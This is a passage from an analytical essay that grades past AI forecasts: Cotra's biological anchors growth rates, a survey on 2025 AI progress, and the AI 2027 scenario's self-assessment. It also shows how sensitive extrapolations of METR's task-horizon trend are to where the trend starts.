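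Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey also gave a date 18 years away. A habit of always saying "in 20 years" is a poor explanation for their answer, because that habit would make the date one year later every year, and the surveyed researchers' date has moved much earlier since 2016.

Public predictions about the near future of AI still tend to be too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review, found that most of the predictions it checked for 2025 overestimated how much AI's capabilities would advance. It also notes a selection effect, because people who expect AI to be impressive are more likely to make striking predictions about the next year.

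### How the biological anchors inputs turned out

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model compares the compute needed for transformative AI with the compute developers can afford. It is one of the few forecasts whose parts can be scored separately. Scott Alexander reviewed it on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, using a report card that John Crox had compiled from Epoch AI's data.

| Growth per year | In Cotra's model | According to the later data |
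|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | about 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | about 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | about 2.4-fold | 10.7-fold |

The first and last figures for Cotra's model come from multiplying the rates she assumed. Alexander puts her expected total at 3.6-fold, which doesn't match those rates.

Besides spending, Cotra was close on the price of computation. Algorithmic progress was her biggest single error, but it accounts for only a little over half of the growth she missed, measured in doublings. The rest came from compute. She ignored the increasing length of training runs, and her smaller errors all made her forecast too low as well.

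A rough calculation shows how much each error mattered. In Cotra's model, effective compute doubles about 30 times between 2025 and the median date of 2052, with nine doublings from spending, eleven from cheaper hardware and ten from better algorithms. At the growth rates in the table, those 30 doublings take much less time:

| Rates used from 2025 | Median date |
|---|---|
| Cotra's own | 2052 |
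| Algorithmic progress corrected | about 2037 |
| Compute growth corrected | about 2038 |
| Both corrected | about 2034 |

Correcting either error alone removes most of the delay. These dates are likely to be somewhat early, because they ignore any limits on spending or algorithms and the largest training runs of 2025 probably cost less than the $1 billion Cotra had assumed. But they also leave out any help that AI gives to AI research. Davidson's version of the model includes that help, and Crox got 2030 when he put the new rates into it.

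Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper on image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous 2012 system, had halved every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold progress a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test they are aiming at than on something so broad. This adjustment accounts for just under a third of her error on algorithms, and the paper's figure accounts for the rest. Later research found that the rate of progress can vary tenfold between tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and most of the gains on it had already been made, while researchers at the frontier still had many left to find.

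The tournament's superforecasters answered a question based on the same image-recognition measure, and their range was about 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold a year. Two careful groups therefore made the same mistake, largely because the only convenient data series measured the wrong thing.

The model was also too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. Two years after it came out, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised it for using single values for important rates such as algorithmic progress. If Cotra had used a range for each rate, the model would have given early dates a much higher chance, even with the same central estimates.

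*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Alexander's review is too kind, because the hard part was always estimating how much compute AGI needs, and Cotra got this seriously wrong. Averaging several guesses helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not when they are unrelated to the answer, and the evolution anchor consists mostly of computation done by nematode worms. Alexander had anticipated this objection, arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and that using only the most plausible one hardly changes the result.

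The compute requirement for AGI is the one part of Cotra's model that can't be checked yet, because nobody has built AGI. If AGI arrives around 2030, she will have been roughly right about the requirement and wrong about the growth rates. If effective compute passes her central estimates and AGI still hasn't arrived, her critics will have been right about the anchors, and the date would be later than the one her model gives with corrected growth rates.

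The two sides also disagree about reasoning models. The critical post says that letting models use more computation when they answer changed how progress depends on training, which is the kind of surprise that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had said would make the forecasting model useless. Alexander sees it as a small bend in a curve that covers twelve powers of ten. He is probably right if the goal is to forecast AGI to the nearest decade, but a bend like that matters a lot when forecasting to the nearest two years.

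### Forecasts for one year ahead

Forecasters have done much better over short periods. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results. Most respondents had been in the field for five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so the group expected fast progress.

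| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
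| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The starting scores for the first three tests include results from OpenAI's o3, which came out while the survey was open. Some people answered before seeing those results, when the best FrontierMath score was 2%, so their forecasts for that test were more impressive than they look in the table.

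The forecasters did well on two of the five benchmarks, were a little too optimistic about one and were too pessimistic about the other two. They made much larger errors about AI's effects outside the laboratory, expecting about half the revenue that the companies earned and more than three times as much public concern as there was.

Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024, and by December the three companies' total was already about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it rose 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, which is far too low.

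Cotra came third in this contest. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she scored her own answers and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Her errors fit poorly with the common view that AI does well on tests but disappoints in practice. A single year isn't much evidence, but customers spent more on AI that year than some of the most enthusiastic forecasters had expected.

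### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario made predictions specific enough to check as time passed. The group published the first full check itself, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which compared how fast each predicted quantity was moving with its pace in the scenario. Overall, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
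|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% task horizon | Two different curves | 1.04x or 0.66x the predicted pace |
| Compute | Rapid growth | Mostly on schedule |

The task horizon has two grades because the forecast's published chart contained a mistake. Progress kept up with the curve the forecast's model implied, but was only two-thirds as fast as the curve on the chart. The overall grade depends on choices such as which curve to use and how to average the predictions. The 65% figure is an average over categories. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but compute then has the most weight, with 7 of the 15 predictions.

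In the scenario, takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence, ran from the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would start 32 months after publication and end at 51 months, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected compute to grow more slowly in future, so they made these dates up to another year later.

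By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 70–90%. This grade isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because they had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the scenario had done worst, and predictions about compute, where it had done well. It is hard to say whether the change raised or lowered the grade. They also admitted some clear misses. China had not combined its AI companies into one national project, and the public was paying less attention to AI than they had predicted.

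Authors who grade themselves can choose what to count, even if they are trying to be fair. The closest thing to an outside assessment comes from the blog Second Thoughts, which objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. It argued that the most important measure was uplift in AI research, where the authors had given themselves only 17%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the 17% was misleading. Since writing the scenario, they had lowered their estimate of uplift in April 2025. If, for example, they had predicted a rise from 1.3x to 1.6x and uplift really rose from 1x to 1.3x, the increase would match their forecast, but measuring from their original starting point would show no growth. The blog's author accepted this and corrected the post.

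The reply is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and nobody can observe that speed-up directly, so the authors graded their most important prediction by comparing one of their own estimates with another. METR, which didn't write the scenario, later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and that is better evidence that the scenario was on a plausible course.

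A grade showing slower progress than forecast also doesn't mean the forecast was badly wrong. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Events should arrive later than a median forecast about half the time.

Kokotajlo also made forecasts in 2021, in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right, a generous verdict from one of his later co-authors. Some of the misses it lists were events he predicted too late. He expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 and the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. As in the survey for 2025, the technology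 arrived on time or early, while the prediction about society was too dramatic.

### Extending the task horizon by five years

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% task horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. METR's estimates of the doubling time depend on whether the trend starts in 2019, 2023 or 2024. Extending each of them for five years gives the following results, with a working year of 2,000 hours:

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Growth in five years | Task horizon in early 2031 |
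|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | about 640-fold | about 4 working years |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 16,000-fold | about 94 working years |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 1.5 million-fold | about 9,000 working years |

All three rows use the same organisation's measurements and assume exponential growth. They differ only in the first year of data, yet the last result is about 2,400 times the first. Even increasing the doubling time in the first row from 196 to 207 days would reduce growth from 640-fold to about 450-fold.

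No other choice has nearly as large an effect:

| Choice | Largest result divided by smallest |
|---|---|
| Low or high end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 |
| 50% or 80% success rate, if both grow equally fast | 10 |
| Low or high end of Moss's interval for the doubling time (3.7 to 5.1 months) | 22 |
| Trend that starts in 2019 or in 2024 | 2,400 |

The accuracy of METR's latest measurement hardly affects a five-year forecast, though people argue about it a lot. An error in this starting point stays the same proportional size however far the forecast extends, while an error in the doubling time grows with every doubling.

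The results look less hopeless when the question is about a date. Here is when each trend reaches a task horizon of one working year and of 100 working years:

| Trend starts in | One working year | 100 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Early 2030 | Second half of 2033 |
| 2023 | Late 2028 | Early 2031 |
| 2024 | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |

The dates for reaching a task horizon of one working year are only a little over two years apart. A forecaster can therefore say with some confidence that the horizon would reach one working year within five years if the trend continues, but would have almost no idea what it would be in 2031. The gap between the dates roughly doubles for the more distant target.

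The larger numbers also become hard to interpret. A task of 9,000 working years would keep 1,800 people busy for five years. Nobody does that much work as a single task or has timed anything close to it.

How far to trust a trend depends both on how long it has lasted and on whether spending can keep up with it. OpenAI's 2018 trend had run for six years, longer than either of the two faster trends here, but it failed because nobody could afford to continue it. Extending the task-horizon trend by two or three years is reasonable because spending can probably keep growing for that long, but the second half of a ten-year forecast needs a separate argument.

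### What the record implies for ten years

The best forecasts so far have been about named benchmarks one year ahead. Forecasts of spending and compute did reasonably well when forecasters worked out what companies could afford and wanted to build, as Cotra and the AI Futures Project did. They did badly when forecasters only extended the trend from the latest few years, whether it was steep or flat. Forecasts of revenue and public reactions missed by a factor of two or more within a year.

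None of the detailed modern forecasts has run for ten years yet, but the errors so far suggest how far off a ten-year forecast could be. Cotra assumed about 1.3 doublings of effective compute a year, and later data show 3.4. At that rate, something she expected in one year would take about four and a half months, and something she expected in ten years would take less than four years. Progress has been slower than AI 2027 predicted. At 65% of the predicted pace, something expected in one year takes about 18 months, and something expected in ten years takes more than 15 years.

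If a forecaster today places a milestone ten years away, errors no bigger than those of Cotra and the AI Futures Project could put its arrival as early as 2030 or as late as 2042. Both were careful and explained their reasoning, so a ten-year forecast with a much narrower range needs a good explanation. This range also leaves out the possibility that the forecast is wrong about what the milestone requires.

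Combining forecasts helps a little. In the 2022 tournament, the group's median was clearly more accurate than a typical member, but neither individuals nor the median beat a formula that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that such formulas did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. AI progress is neither rare nor slow, but the result still suggests starting from the trend and departing from it only for a specific reason.

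So far, short-term accuracy hasn't shown whose long-term views to trust. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to how much long-term risk they saw. In the survey for 2025, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. People can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, whose forecasts differ by decades partly because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI.

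The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.
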